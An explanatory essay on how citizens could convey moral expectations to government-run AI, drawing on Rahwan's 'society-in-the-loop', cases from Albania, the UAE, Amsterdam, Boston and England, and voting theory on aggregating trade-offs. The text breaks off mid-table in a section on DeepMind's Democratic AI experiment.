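# How a public could tell a government-run AI what it morally expects

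## What would it mean to keep a governing AI answerable to the public?

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or shapes government decisions with broad effects on society. It might rank applicants for public housing or decide how much longer trips may take in exchange for safer roads. When politicians and civil servants make these decisions, citizens have ways to tell them what they consider right and to remove them if they ignore it. If AI took over much of this work, citizens would need similar ways to state their moral expectations and check that the AI met them. These expectations are what citizens think the AI ought to do, whom it may burden and what it must never do.

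In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Iyad Rahwan (2017), a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, asked who supervises an AI whose function is broad and whose effects reach a whole society. The journal article developed an essay he had published online in August 2016. His examples were an algorithm that controls millions of self-driving cars, news filters that influence the political beliefs of millions of people, and algorithms that allocate resources and labour across an economy. Governments need not run any of these, but an AI that governs is the clearest case.

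Answerability to a single citizen is fairly concrete. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, judge AI policies by whether a person can get notice of a decision, challenge it and see it corrected. Governments' own AI systems do poorly on that test. Agencies have a duty to give notice, but no one can claim it as a right, and the provisions on challenge and correction are only advisory. Even if a government made all three enforceable rights, the body hearing an appeal would need a rule for deciding whether the decision was wrong. Someone must set that rule, and Rahwan wants the society that lives under it to do so.

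### Why a human supervisor is not enough

Engineers usually supervise a machine by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person monitors the automated process and can correct it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan gives this person two jobs. The first is to spot misbehaviour and act on it. For example, when a credit-scoring system turns down an adult because her age was mistyped, an official can see from her photograph that she is an adult. The second is to bear the consequences if the system does harm, which gives the person a reason to prevent it.

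Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reverse its outputs and stop it, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These duties will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to an annotated copy of *Article 14*.

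Supervisors often fail at the job, though. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which bankers and human-resources staff in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI. They followed the advice equally often whether or not the developers had programmed the AI for fairness, and interviews and workshops showed that they often put company interests first. These were private-sector professionals, but police officers in Durham, England, seem to have behaved similarly. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a tool they used from 2017 to rate a suspect's risk of reoffending. The officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently went along with the rating.

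Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on machines "automation bias". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Good design may therefore reduce it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), criticises policymakers for making human oversight central to regulation without examining whether people can do it effectively.

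Rahwan's concern was that a supervisor needs to know what the system is for. Better training and more time might make supervisors more alert, but would not solve this problem. In his account, human-in-the-loop control works for goals that everybody shares, such as landing a plane safely. Current definitions make the same assumption. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) have the overseer step in when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it, so somebody must have established the criteria beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the person who sets a system's objectives and reviews its overall performance the human "over the loop", but does not specify who that should be when people want different things.

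### An example: who gets the flat?

Take an invented city whose AI allocates social housing. Whenever a flat falls vacant, the AI scores every household on the list by three things: medical need on a scale from 0 to 10, the number of children living in overcrowded rooms, and years of waiting. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and offers the flat to the household with the highest score:

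score = (*a* × medical need) + (*b* × overcrowded children) + (*c* × years of waiting)

Three households are on the list, and the city is considering three sets of weights.

| Household | Medical need | Overcrowded children | Years waiting | Score if *a*=3, *b*=5, *c*=1 | Score if *a*=2, *b*=6, *c*=1 | Score if *a*=1, *b*=3, *c*=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on dialysis | 8 | 0 | 2 | **26** | 18 | 12 |
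| Couple with three children | 1 | 3 | 3 | 21 | **23** | 16 |
| Man living alone | 2 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 15 | **24** |

Each household comes first under one of the three sets of weights. A supervisor looking for errors will find none, because the data and arithmetic are correct. She would need to know how many years of waiting should count as much as one child in an overcrowded room. The first set puts it at five years, the second at six, and the third at one and a half. A housing officer can say what overcrowding does to children and what a long wait does to a single man, but she cannot derive that number from her expertise.

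People can also disagree about whether a machine should decide at all. Ito (2016), who credits Rahwan with the phrase "society in the loop", described a meeting where some participants proposed letting machines make bail and parole decisions. A philosopher and several clergy replied that society needs human judges, and that this mattered more than getting the correct answer. Ito doubted that a human in the loop would resolve the dispute, since the human might wrongly overrule the machine or become complacent and let it decide. He preferred a machine that the public trained and could test.

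### The algorithmic social contract

Rahwan summarized his proposal as "society-in-the-loop = human-in-the-loop + social contract." A human still supervises the system, and the people it affects agree on what the supervisor should enforce.

Social contract theory holds that a government is legitimate because the people it governs consent to it, or would consent if asked under fair conditions. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that strangers can cooperate only if a sovereign has the power to enforce their agreements. He gave that sovereign enormous power, which later thinkers, including John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, limited by requiring the sovereign to carry out the general will of the people and answer for violations of their basic rights. In the twentieth century, John Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy.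 Much of the social contract consists of unwritten norms that people follow and expect others to follow. In Rahwan's "algorithmic social contract", machines carry out part of this contract.

He says society must agree on two things. The first is how to trade off values, such as security against privacy, or one notion of fairness against another. The second is who gains and who loses. If driverless cars make roads safer, for example, somebody has to decide how to divide that safety between passengers and pedestrians. The housing weights involve both kinds of decision. They reflect how much importance the city gives to illness compared with a long wait, and every extra point for families lowers the chances of people without children. Society would also have to name the rights that the AI must respect whatever the weights are. For instance, the city might forbid it to consider an applicant's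 ethnic origin.

"Must agree" is a demanding requirement. Rahwan's article is a conceptual proposal with no reported trial, so it gives no evidence that a large population could reach such an agreement. People who disagree about housing will probably go on disagreeing, but they might agree on a procedure whose result they accept even when they lose, which democracies already rely on. It helps that nobody would have to consult the public about each flat. Rahwan compares his loop to public feedback on legislation, which is slower than an operator's corrections. Residents would revise the weights every few years, and the AI would apply them in between.

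### From expectations to instructions

Rahwan saw three gaps between the idea and its practice. The first is in articulating values. Lawyers and ethicists are good at noticing when a system violates a principle, but they cannot always state the principle in a form that engineers can implement.

Someone then has to quantify the trade-offs before anyone can negotiate them. Regulators already do this when they set a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents but make roads unusable, so regulators look for a balance that the public accepts and adjust it as they learn. Rahwan expects this to be harder with AI, because small design choices can shift risk from one group to another in ways that are hard to trace, and a system that learns may drift from the balance its programmers intended.

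The last gap is in verifying compliance. Engineers cannot always describe what their system does in terms that a legal theorist can compare with a standard, and even "fairness" has several mathematical definitions. (Rahwan's remedies include professional auditors of algorithms.)

Closing these gaps takes four steps. Elicitation means collecting people's moral expectations, whether by vote, poll, discussion or, as Rahwan also suggests, analysis of what they write on social media. In the housing city, one resident might say that a child in an overcrowded room should count for five years of waiting, and another that it should count for one. Aggregation combines such answers into a single instruction. Encoding turns the instruction into something that controls the AI's decisions, here three numbers and a list of prohibitions. Checking compares the flats that the AI actually allocates with what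 the residents asked for. The steps then have to be repeated, because people's values change along with the technology. Rahwan's example is how smartphones changed expectations of privacy.

Somebody also has to decide whose expectations to collect. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing. The city in the housing example could ask all its residents, only the people on the waiting list, or also the families who left because they found nowhere to live. Many of the people in overcrowded homes are children, who cannot vote. Baum argues that designers cannot leave such questions to the process itself, because the process needs an electorate before it can start. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women gained the vote only after men voted to grant it.

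He concludes from this and similar choices about measurement and aggregation that a society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to discover. Different procedures give different views, and whoever picks the procedure has made an ethical choice. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise hold that combining people's opinions only moves the moral decision elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. One such decision is whether to average opinions, and *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI in public space, warns that averaging by default can hide harms to minorities.

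These objections seem right, and they give reason to doubt that consulting the public would spare designers from making moral judgements. They are much weaker as reasons not to consult the public at all. Every election depends on earlier choices about who may vote and how to count the votes, and citizens can live with those choices if they can see and reopen them.

### What people want and what they think is right

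If asked which weights he would like, the man who has waited eleven years may well pick the third set because it gives him the flat, which is a personal preference. But if asked which rule the city should follow for everyone, he may say that a woman on dialysis should go before him. This second answer is a moral expectation, and it is what a governing AI would need to hear from him. The economist John Harsanyi relied on a similar distinction between "ethical" and "subjective" preferences in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955).

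What people would choose for themselves can differ from what they think is right. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about self-driving cars that would, among other things, kill their own passenger to save ten others. Respondents praised such cars and were glad to have them on the road. But when asked to divide a budget of points according to what they would buy, they gave the self-sacrificing car a median of 33, closer to the cars they valued least than to the one they valued most. A channel that recorded only purchases would have missed what these people thought was right. But the cars were hypothetical. People on a real waiting list have much more to lose, and some would surely present their own interest as a principle. The wording of the question can discourage that but probably not prevent it.

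### How citizens instruct a human government

Rahwan notes that citizens already use elections, opinion polls, civil society organisations and the media to tell their governments what they morally expect. Officials do the detailed work, and citizens judge the outcome.

These channels convey fairly rough instructions. A party might win the housing city's election on a promise to put families first that doesn't mention years of waiting. A poll could ask about waiting directly. A tenants' association would bring cases that no pollster had thought of, and a newspaper might report on a family the rules had overlooked. Human officials can work with this because they live in the same society as the voters and have a fair idea of what the promise meant. They can fill in the gaps and make exceptions for cases nobody foresaw. The scoring formula, however, can't rank anyone without all three numbers.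 A more capable AI might read the party's manifesto and choose the numbers itself, but its interpretation would also be a political decision, and residents would want to check it.

Elections, unlike the other channels, also let citizens replace the people in charge. Nobody knows how to punish an algorithm, as Rahwan points out, so somebody has to answer for it. Ito hoped that a public that had trained a machine would feel responsible for what the machine did. That is possible, but responsibility spread over a million residents may not move any of them to act. Voting out the councillors who chose the weights is a more familiar remedy, but it works only if those councillors did choose the weights and their successors have the authority and technical means to change them.

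## How far do governments already let algorithms decide, and has the public had a say?

As of late 2026, no government is known to have put an AI in charge of broad public functions, but governments have for years used narrower algorithms to grade pupils, plan school days and choose which benefit claims to investigate. Some governments keep public registers of these uses, but the registers are incomplete. Albania and the United Arab Emirates have announced plans that go much further than these uses.

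An AI advises if nothing happens until an official acts on its output, and it decides if its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The distinction is unclear in practice, since officials often follow advice without much thought, as the police officers in Durham did. A system can also do both. If an algorithm picks which benefit claimants to investigate, an official may still rule on each claim, but the algorithm has already decided who has to go through an investigation.

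### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual minister called Diella to clean up public procurement, which is how a state buys goods and services. Diella was to manage and award all public contracts, with no human involvement in the bidding, according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). But Rama also said that he was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). The speech that the government wrote for the avatar's debut in parliament also described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported.

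Diella began as a chatbot that helps people use e-Albania, the government's online portal, and this is still the only work it is known to do. The government counts more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Diella seems to have done nothing in procurement yet. A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The same article quotes a digital expert in Tirana who calls Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. The government also uses AI for some less publicised work, translating legislation and aligning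 Albanian law with that of the European Union, according to Brojka's *AI in public Procurement* (2026).

Rama presented a new procurement model in November 2026 and said that work on its electronic system was about to start. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, technology will support every stage while people make the decisions. Diella will hold a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. But Rama also said in the speech that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Specifications and bid scores largely determine who wins a contract, even if a human signs it.

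Rama also dropped part of the original idea. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". (Gjoni is a second AI assistant, which Rama announced at the same event.) If the government keeps this promise, losing bidders will be able to check whether the system followed its rules, but this won't give them any influence over the rules.

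The decree that formed Rama's cabinet does not list Diella as a member, and its Article 2 makes Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to the German broadcaster DW. The state's information-technology agency, AKSHI, built Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. But the government has never named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, ABC Color reports, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. The party's politicians had earlier asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or contributed to fraud.

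That question became more pressing when prosecutors charged AKSHI's director with corruption and placed her under house arrest. They suspect officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Nobody has found signs that the group used Diella. Still, an AI offers limited protection against corruption if the people who configure it take bribes. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that such a system could become a black box that centralises power.

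Albanians have had little say in this. Rama won the 2025 election on a promise to join the European Union by 2030, which requires Albania to reduce corruption, so he can claim a mandate for that. He announced Diella only after the vote, and there is no record of a consultation on what should count when it compares bids.

Honest procurement involves trade-offs, so there was reason to ask the public even though hardly anyone defends bribery. Rama boasted in November that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of Albania's public contracts, against 46% in the European Union. An AI that scored bids on price alone might lower that share, and Albanians could reasonably disagree about whether the savings were worth it.

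### The United Arab Emirates' plans

The UAE's cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office on 14 April 2025. According to the Dubai Media Office, it is meant to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services, track the laws' daily effects on people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. Middle East AI News reported that this is expected to make the legislative process up to 70% faster. The law firm BSA Law reads the plan as leaving the final say to humans, with the AI system as an adviser. Like the AI in the housing example, the system would still need someone to tell it how much each effect of a law matters.

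In September 2026 the UAE cabinet added an AI adviser of its own. It consists of 32 specialised systems that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal, link it to national priorities and make recommendations from an approved set of sources, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. At the same meeting ministers approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It is unclear whether the AI would draft the text after ministers have agreed or take over part of the deliberation.

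In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), participants in a national programme for experts said that the AI adviser would not replace ministers' judgement. One participant, Sultan AlRaeesi, wanted its growing role to come with rules on transparency, validation and accountability. Another expected AI to go from supporting decisions to helping carry them out and monitoring the results. The state published these comments, which come from people close to the project, and they give little indication of how ministers use the advice.

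In ordinary administration, the UAE government aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). In November the cabinet adopted a strategy with the same 50% target and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The cabinet also wants to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to offer everyone an AI assistant called Mira from March 2027, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. FedAI is supposed to manage government processes with little human intervention, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

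If the UAE meets its targets, many of its AI systems will decide rather than advise. The 50% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the strategy counts procedures "supported by" agentic AI. That could describe a system that grants permits by itself or one that fills in a form for a clerk.

The government both sets the aims of these systems and checks them. A ministerial council supervises the programme. A new AI and Data Authority proposes policy, runs data platforms, sets standards and ensures federal bodies comply with them. It reports to the cabinet, and the minister for AI chairs it, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026).

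Residents give the UAE government some feedback, and it reported 92% customer satisfaction with its priority services in September. But a satisfaction score measures how people liked the service they got, not whether they think its rules are right. The official announcements describe no consultation on what the AI should aim for. Voters also cannot remove the ministers who choose those aims, because the government is not elected. The Federal National Council is advisory, and only half of its members are elected, by voters whom the emirates' rulers select.

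So neither country can yet show how a public responds to an AI that governs. Better evidence comes from smaller algorithms that affected people enough to make them object.

### Amsterdam: a fair model that claimants did not want

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun for *MIT Technology Review*, describes the project.

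The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. An early version still wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, because it had learned from past investigations. The team then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, until the gaps between groups almost disappeared.

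The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, objecting both to the risk of bias and to using a model to look for suspects among people who had asked for help. Reweighting could not resolve the second objection, because the city would still be treating applicants as suspects even if the model treated every group equally.

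Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot of Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023, using about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, but in the other direction, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

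Of the four steps from expectation to instruction, Amsterdam carried out elicitation and checking, and did the checking unusually well. The process failed between those steps because no procedure obliged the city to combine the council's answer with other views or to act on it, so the developers encoded the city's own idea of fairness. Even that encoding failed once the city used the model on new applicants.

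The claimants' representatives could neither change the objective nor stop the system. The city ended Smart Check because of the pilot's results, and would probably have kept it over the representatives' objection if it had worked as intended. The council had few members, and they did not speak for all taxpayers or all claimants, so a city could defend overruling them. But it should then have to explain its reasons to an elected body. Ending the pilot did not make welfare checks fair either, since Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose past investigations had biased the first model.

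### Boston: a survey about the wrong question

Boston staggers its school start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. In 2017 the school district asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for help with the bus routes and the timetable. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin describe the result in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). Their algorithm searches possible timetables, estimates what the buses would cost under each one, and scores each timetable against several goals.

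Officials set the goals. Boston's School Committee wanted teenagers to start later, because early starts deprive them of sleep, and younger children to finish before late afternoon. It also wanted to save money on buses. The algorithm did very well by these measures, and its schedule would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before eight o'clock from about three quarters to 6%.

To achieve this, roughly 85% of schools would have had to change their hours. Some primary schools would have opened at 7:15 a.m. and closed at 1:15 p.m., long before most parents finish work. The district published the times in December 2017 and withdrew them about two weeks later, after parents protested at meetings and in petitions.

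The district had surveyed parents beforehand about which start times they preferred, but it had not asked how much disruption it would be right to impose on some families so that other people's teenagers could sleep longer. The elicitation step therefore collected personal preferences when the district needed moral expectations. Officials then chose the weights, and the encoding step worked as intended. Joi Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts made a similar point in the *Boston Globe* at the time, arguing that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked it to do.

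This algorithm was only advisory. The district chose whether to adopt its timetable, so parents had time to block it before any school changed its hours. But they could not propose other weights, such as a heavy penalty for moving a primary school by more than half an hour, and see the resulting timetable, even though the algorithm could easily have computed one. So Boston kept its old start times, including the early ones for teenagers, and the families who would have gained from the change lost out to those who protested more effectively.

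The bus routes were received differently. The district adopted the researchers' routing algorithm, which removed 50 buses and saved about five million dollars a year. It didn't change school hours, and few people object to spending less to take the same children to the same schools. This fits Rahwan's claim that expert supervision is enough when everyone shares the goal.

### England: the exam grades of 2020

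England cancelled its school exams in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. Instead, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be too high and built a statistical model to adjust them.

For large groups, the model gave little weight to the teachers' estimates and used their rankings. It started with the distribution of grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, and adjusted it if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the grades in rank order.

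Imagine a class of 20 at a school where 10% of pupils usually got an A, 25% a B, 40% a C and 25% a D. If this year's pupils had similar earlier results to past pupils, the grades came out as follows.

| Place in the teacher's ranking | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A |
| 3–7 | B |
| 8–15 | C |
| 16–20 | D |

The pupil in third place got a B even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A. The best pupil could not get an A*, the highest grade, because nobody at the school had recently achieved one. The statistics were too unreliable for groups of about five pupils or fewer, so Ofqual used the teachers' estimates for those, and a mixture of estimates and statistics for groups of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top grades rose by more than twice as many percentage points as that of state comprehensives.

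Ofqual published the A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils demonstrated outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher.

This algorithm decided the grades pupils received, and universities acted on them the same day. The appeals process was designed mainly for schools whose past results were a poor guide or whose data contained errors. A pupil could hardly use it to argue that her school's record should have no bearing on her grade, which was the moral objection most protesters had.

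Ofqual had consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had already set the main objective. On 31 March he had directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years as far as possible. The consultation was about how to do this, so it came too late to affect what the model was for. The model met the minister's objective, as national results stayed close to those of 2019. Ofqual had also tested how accurately the model predicted the grades of an earlier year, but even a fairly accurate prediction can be an unacceptable way to treat a person.

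Williamson's objective was reasonable. A sharp rise in grades in one year makes them less useful to universities and employers, and puts pupils from other years at a disadvantage. After the reversal, the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for thousands of students they had turned away. Perhaps people who had considered these problems in April would have accepted some version of the model, with an individual check for pupils whom it marked down by more than one grade. But they had no way to ask for that, and in August they could only choose between the model's grades and the teachers'.

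The protests in England and Boston worked quickly partly because thousands of people learned on the same day what the algorithm had done to them, or was about to do, and could compare notes. The agents the UAE plans would handle applications one by one throughout the year, so people who were treated badly might never find out how many others were in the same position.

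## How can votes become instructions for a machine?

Families in Boston and pupils in England each stopped an algorithm, but they could not tell it what to do instead. Large populations usually instruct their governments by voting, so residents might vote on what an algorithm should do.

An ordinary election cannot supply the three weights that the housing AI in the invented city needs. A voter with five parties to pick from can make only one of five choices, and that choice has to cover taxes, schools and policing as well as housing.

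Residents could instead rank the criteria by importance, or state an exchange rate between them, such as how many years on the list should count as much as one overcrowded child. They could also live under different rules and then vote for the one they want to keep. Most research on rankings and exchange rates is mathematical, while a team at the AI company DeepMind has had people play a laboratory game under different rules and then vote on them.

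### Ranking the criteria

Suppose the residents form three blocs of equal size with these rankings:

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | Medical need | Overcrowding | Waiting time |
| Second | Overcrowding | Waiting time | Medical need |
| Least important | Waiting time | Medical need | Overcrowding |

Medical need beats overcrowding by two to one, with the votes of blocs A and C. Overcrowding beats waiting time by the same margin, with the votes of A and B. Waiting time nevertheless beats need by two to one, with the votes of B and C. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though every resident has a coherent ranking. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes.

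The city could hide the cycle by holding the votes one after another, but an official who sets the order could then pick the winner. If residents first choose between need and overcrowding, need wins and then loses to waiting time. If they first choose between overcrowding and waiting time, overcrowding wins and then loses to need.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of counting rankings removes the problem entirely. He looked at rules that combine the rankings of two or more voters, over at least three options, into one collective ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet these conditions:

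- It works for any rankings the voters might hand in.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter puts one option above another, the collective ranking does too (unanimity).
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters order those two, not on where they put a third (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails.

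Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five. Majority votes on pairs can produce cycles, as the three blocs show. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, but it violates independence. If 60 of 100 residents rank medical need above waiting time and 40 rank them the other way round, need wins. If an official then adds years of residence in the city as a third criterion, and everyone ranks it just below waiting time, need gets 60 × 2 = 120 points. Waiting time gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins, although nobody has changed how they rank it against need.

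Voters can sometimes give a coherent instruction despite Arrow's theorem. If one bloc had a majority, its ranking would win every pairwise vote. Cycles also disappear if the options lie along a line, like tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. (An odd number of voters avoids ties.) Otherwise, a city can give up one of Arrow's conditions and try to choose the one that matters least to it.

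A more basic defect of rankings, for the housing AI, is that they omit how much more one factor matters than another. Even if all residents agreed that need matters most and waiting time least, their ranking would not specify whether a child in an overcrowded home should count for as much as two years of waiting or twenty.

### Putting numbers on the trade-offs

In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015), Conitzer, Brill and Freeman proposed that voters supply such numbers. Their examples are environmental, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline. They doubt that most questions of this kind have an objectively correct answer, so a society would have to settle on one. Each voter could state a number, and the society could adopt the median, the middle value when the votes are in order. Rahwan lists such crowdsourcing among the ways to state values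 in a form engineers can program.

To try it in the housing city, let the AI record medical need simply as an emergency or no emergency. Three residents vote as follows:

| | One emergency, in overcrowded children | One overcrowded child, in years of waiting | One emergency, in years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **Median** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

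Each voter's numbers are consistent, because the last is the product of the other two, but the medians are not. If an emergency is worth two children and a child is worth two years, an emergency should be worth four years, yet the median is three. This matters when the AI has to rank, for example, a household with an emergency, another with two overcrowded children and a third that has waited three and a half years. The emergency ties with the children, the children come before the long wait, and the long wait comes before the emergency, so the AI's ranking is circular again.

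The simplest fix is to ask for only two of the rates and calculate the third, but the result depends on which question the city leaves out. Without the last column, an emergency is worth four years. Without the middle one, an emergency is worth three years and a child is worth one and a half years. Without the first, an emergency is worth only one and a half children.

Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, keep all the votes and look for the consistent set of rates that departs least from them. They first try adding up the plain differences between the chosen rates and the votes, but the result then depends on the units. In the housing example, the method makes an emergency worth one and a half children if the city counts waiting time in months, and two if it counts in decades. Months produce larger numbers, so departing from the votes on waiting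 time adds more to the total, and the method adjusts the other rate instead.

Their preferred method compares logarithms, which means that it measures disagreement as a ratio. A rate of two is then as far from one as it is from four. Writing *t* for a chosen rate and *tᵢ* for voter *i*'s rate, the method minimises

the sum, over all voters and all pairs of goods, of |log *t* − log *tᵢ*|

among rates that multiply together correctly. A change of units no longer affects the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues proved that within this family of methods only the logarithmic one has a strong form of this property and also picks the median when there are just two goods to compare.

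But it produces a tie with the three voters above. The combinations 1.5 × 2 = 3, 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4 all score the same, as do many in between, so an emergency could be worth anything from three to four years. Thousands of varied votes would usually narrow the range, but the city would still need a tie-break.

How the ballot breaks up a question also affects the result. In an example from the 2015 paper, voters agree that a gallon of gasoline contributes one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence. One voter thinks the unit of warming is as bad as two bags of trash and the unit of dependence as bad as one. A second voter thinks the reverse, and a third values each at one bag. The median for each harm is one bag, so adding the medians makes a gallon as bad as two bags. But two of the three voters think a gallon is as bad as three bags, so the median would have been three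 if the ballot had asked about gallons directly.

Exchange rates suit a governing AI better than rankings do, because the answers already have the form of weights. There is little evidence that people can give them, though. The 2016 experiments used computer-generated votes and tested how fast and how well algorithms could find the answer. Real voters may be uncomfortable naming an exact number, and Conitzer and his co-authors suggest they could give a range instead. Some expectations also have no exchange rate. A resident who thinks the AI must never consider ethnic origin has no number of years in mind that would make up for doing so.

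### When voters misstate their views

In the Borda example, the 60 residents who care most about medical need lost to a minority of 40. They can reverse that by falsely ranking waiting time last, below years of residence. Need then still gets 120 points, but residence gets 100 and waiting time falls to 80.

No ordinary voting rule entirely prevents strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get a result they like better. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that select a single winner from rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under any such rule, unless one voter always decides the winner, there is some situation in which a voter benefits from misreporting her ranking.

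The theorem shows that such situations exist, but it doesn't show that they are common or that voters can recognise them. The 60 residents would need to know roughly how the others will vote and to act together. A single resident could hardly organise this, but a large landlords' or tenants' association might.

The theorem does not apply to the median when residents vote on a single exchange rate and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number. Suppose the votes are 1, 2 and 3. If the third voter reports 30 instead, the median is still 2, and she can move it only by reporting less than 2, which takes it further from what she wants. With an average, her exaggeration would raise the result from 2 to 11. The median may lose this protection when several rates are adjusted to make them consistent, and Conitzer and colleagues left open whether voters could gain by lying under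 their method of adjustment. A median also does not stop someone from voting several times under different names, which would be a particular danger online.

The city could also draw one ballot at random and follow it. A resident would have no reason to lie, because her ballot would matter only if it were drawn, and then it alone would decide the outcome.

### Voting on rules that people have tried

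A resident may not know what an exchange rate would do to her city until she has lived with it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people vote on rules they had just experienced in a four-player investment game. In each round, the players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player always received ten coins, and the other three received between two and ten each, depending on the game.

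The researchers wanted an AI to find a rule that players would vote for. It had three main rivals. A strict egalitarian rule shares the fund equally. A libertarian rule gives each player her own contribution back with the growth. A liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they put in. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, while the others each contribute both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

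| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
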